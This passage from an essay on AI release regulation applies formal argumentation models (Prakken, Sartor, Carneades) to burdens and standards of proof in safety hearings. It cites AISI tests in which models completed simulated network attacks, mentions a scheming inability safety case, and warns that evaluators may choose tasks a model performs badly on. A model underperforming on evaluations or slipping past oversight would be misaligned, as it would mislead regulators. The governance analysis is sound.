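The undercutter needs its own standard of proof. In the logic that Prakken and Sartor use in their 2011 paper, an undercutter defeats its target, however strong the target is, unless someone defeats the undercutter. A thin but unanswered doubt about the testing could therefore defeat an argument with a strength of 0.9. Carneades, by contrast, requires the exception to meet a standard of proof. It is the better guide here because almost any test leaves some doubt about whether the testers tried hard enough.

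The developer could also have answered the undercutter without its logs. Goemans and colleagues accept that less thorough testing may be enough for a scenario with unskilled attackers, who are unlikely to build elaborate tools or pay for very long runs. The challenger could reply, as AISI points out, that the cost per token is falling, so a run that is too expensive today may soon be affordable.

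Developers of the most capable models are losing the option of arguing from inability. In tests that AISI reported in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for such systems. Their developers would then have to argue that safeguards prevent misuse. A hearing could follow the same moves, but the undercutter would be different. For example, a customer who builds a product on the model gets it without the developer's own oversight, so evidence that the oversight works inside the company may have little bearing on the product.

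### Advice for the regulator

The regulator should fix the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof before seeing the evidence. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, a regulator who chose the standard afterwards could justify either decision. The formal models take the burden and standard as inputs, which cannot be derived from weighing the arguments. In Prakken's model, the judge determines the burdens of persuasion between the pleadings and the decision.

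That is too late for a safety dispute, because the parties need to know what they have to achieve. Prakken and Sartor note in their 2009 paper that anyone who judges who is winning partway through a case has to guess which standards the decider will apply at the end. A developer who knew it needed a margin of 0.3 would see that it had to answer the laboratory's result, while one who expected preponderance might stop at 0.7.

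Whoever holds the evidence should have to produce it. Prakken's *burden* move lets the regulator order this while the parties are still arguing. The challenger should first give some reason for the request, such as AISI's findings about token limits. Otherwise, it could demand every log the company has. The rule should apply to the challenger's evidence too. If, after move 5, the regulator had ordered the laboratory to hand over its transcripts, they would have revealed any hints in time, and nobody would have needed the late letter.

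A regulator that excludes an item should give reasons, which the model's *illegal* move leaves out, and should check what the exclusion changes. It can do this by deciding the case both with and without the item. In the invented dispute, the developer wins on preponderance with or without the letter. On the higher standard, the regulator would refuse release without the letter but allow it with the letter if the challenger has no answer to it. In that case a missed deadline is a poor reason to end the matter, and the regulator should tell the developer that a new application with the letter could succeed.

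Finally, the decision should answer every live attack on the arguments it relies on. This follows from the calculation of what is in and out, which exposed the unanswered attacks in the tent case. If the regulator wrote only that the developer's tests were thorough, the laboratory's result would still be in and the developer would still be losing, whatever the regulator announced. Prakken and Sartor describe the adjudicator's work as pruning a tree. The adjudicator starts with every conflict the parties have raised, cuts off each attack that is too weak to count and everything that depends on it, then checks who wins. A regulator could publish the result as a list, with a sentence or two for each attack.

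The permission should also name the version of the model and the conditions of the tests. AISI found that a later version of a model it had already tested could do noticeably more, although the company had not released a new model. A decision about one version is therefore weak evidence about the next.

### Should the developer have to prove safety?

Several authors would put the burden of persuasion on developers. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and Krueger, 2024) proposes that companies developing high-risk AI should have to show that certain risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. *Taking control* (2023) compares AI development with other dangerous experiments, where people commonly expect whoever runs the experiment to show that the risk is acceptable. It criticises company policies that let development continue until tests reveal a dangerous ability, because such policies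 reverse the burden.

The last row of the table of settings supports this criticism. If neither side has a working argument and the challenger has to prove danger, the model goes on the market. A developer could then gain by testing as little as possible, because less testing would produce less evidence against it.

Other common arguments support weaker conclusions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that society has to rely heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and calls for the government or neutral experts to make sure they investigate properly. This is a good reason to give developers the burden of production. But once they have handed over their logs, their better knowledge is no longer a reason for them to lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose the risk categories,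 set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards sufficient. This is a reason for someone else to decide, whichever side has the burden.

The better argument for making developers persuade the regulator is that wrongly permitting a release can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. The victims of a wrongly permitted release may be hospital patients who had no part in the dispute and cannot undo the harm, whereas a developer who is wrongly refused can usually run more tests and apply again.

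On the other side, AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks based on precaution suit older kinds of AI better than general models such as ChatGPT, and argues for rules for specific applications instead. It is easier to show that a tool for reading X-rays is safe than to show that a model is safe for everything people might ask of it. This is a sound objection to making developers prove safety in general, but it has less force against making them prove a narrow claim about cyberattacks, because attackers will not follow rules written for specific applications.

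One commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof*, an online post in favour of putting that burden on the developer, prefers the phrase "burden of evidence", because in practice a company can show only that it spent a certain amount of effort looking for problems and found none. But a legal burden of proof does not require certainty. Under the preponderance standard, the developer needs only a stronger case than the challenger's.

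The other commenter worries that strict rules could stop a responsible company from deploying first and leave the field to a less responsible one. This worry is more serious if the rival does not need permission from the same regulator, in which case the regulator can count the danger as part of the harm from a wrong refusal. In the earlier example, losses of 99 from a wrong approval and 1 from a wrong refusal put the threshold for the probability of safety at 0.99. If the threat from a careless rival raised the loss from a wrong refusal to 11, the threshold would fall to $99/110 = 0.9$. The regulator should ask for evidence that the rival exists, because every developer has an incentive to claim that one does.

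A burden that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and this could happen if inability arguments fail before developers have good arguments about safeguards. A limited release would help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects that requiring developers to show safety would encourage them to release models in phases. Suppose that a release to a few vetted users would cause a tenth of the harm if the model is unsafe and lose half the benefit if it is safe. With the original losses of 99 and 1, and a probability of 0.98 that the model is safe, the expected losses are:

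| Decision | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | $0.02 \times 99$ | 1.98 |
| Refusal | $0.98 \times 1$ | 0.98 |
| Limited release | $0.02 \times 9.9 + 0.98 \times 0.5$ | 0.69 |

The limited release is the best choice if the probability of safety is between about 0.95 and 0.994. The developer therefore has to prove less to get a limited release than to get a full one. This works only if the developer can keep the release limited, which is impossible once it has published the model's weights.

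On balance, a developer who wants permission to release a model should have the burden of persuasion, and the standard should rise with the scope of the release. The regulator also needs people who can judge the evidence, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out. Without them, a developer could meet its burden with a long document that nobody was able to question.

### Objections to the comparison with a court

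A regulator can run its own tests, whereas a court mostly waits for the parties to bring it evidence. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on cyber tasks. They began with the same settings, including a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied them. One of their questions was how often the token limit caused a failure, which is what the invented challenger wanted to know. A regulator with such a team could have answered the undercutter without the developer's logs, and perhaps without the challenger.

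But people can dispute the settings of official tests too. If the regulator's testers got stronger results than the developer, the developer should be able to ask whether the testers had switched off the AI model's safeguards. In Prakken's model, the adjudicator can add arguments only after the adversaries have stopped speaking, so the developer could not ask. It would be better for the testers to report during the pleadings and for different officials to decide, much as the NRC separates its staff from its licensing boards. The regulator would still need a burden and standard of proof after investigating, because its own tests could leave the two cases at 0.6 each.

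Secrecy is a harder problem. Transcripts of successful cyberattacks could teach others to carry them out. Goemans and colleagues note that governments may keep some attack methods secret, so a developer might not know which scenarios to test. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) recommends independent auditors and a layered safety case that shows some readers more than others. In the invented dispute, the public could see the scores and the reasons for each ruling, the challenger's experts could read the logs, and only the regulator's testers would need the working attack code.

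Layers do not help if neither side is allowed to see the evidence. For example, an intelligence agency might tell the regulator that criminals were already using a test version of the model. The regulator could appoint someone with security clearance to challenge that evidence on the developer's behalf, but they could not discuss the details with the developer's engineers. The hearing would be less fair than an ordinary trial, but fairer than an informal review, in which the regulator could rely on the secret evidence without anyone questioning it.

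The parties are also badly matched. The volunteers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* never received the company's analyses of possible hazards, if it had any. They did not know whether "the model" included memory, tools and other software around it. A challenger in that position could not tell whether an outside laboratory had tested the same system as the developer. The regulator would correct this by ordering the developer to produce evidence, and it could pay for the challenger's experts.

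The regulator can also raise points that a weak challenger misses. Nobody in the invented dispute asked who chose the developer's test tasks, although Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the model performs badly on. The regulator should ask the developer about this before the pleadings end, while the developer can still answer. This means relaxing Prakken's rule that the adjudicator may not ask questions.

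A civil court has nothing to decide until somebody sues, but a regulator has to rule on the developer's application even if no challenger comes forward. Under the preponderance standard, even a very weak argument for safety would then succeed, because nothing opposed it. The regulator should therefore appoint a challenger for any release that could do serious harm, and give that challenger the same access to the logs as a volunteer would get.
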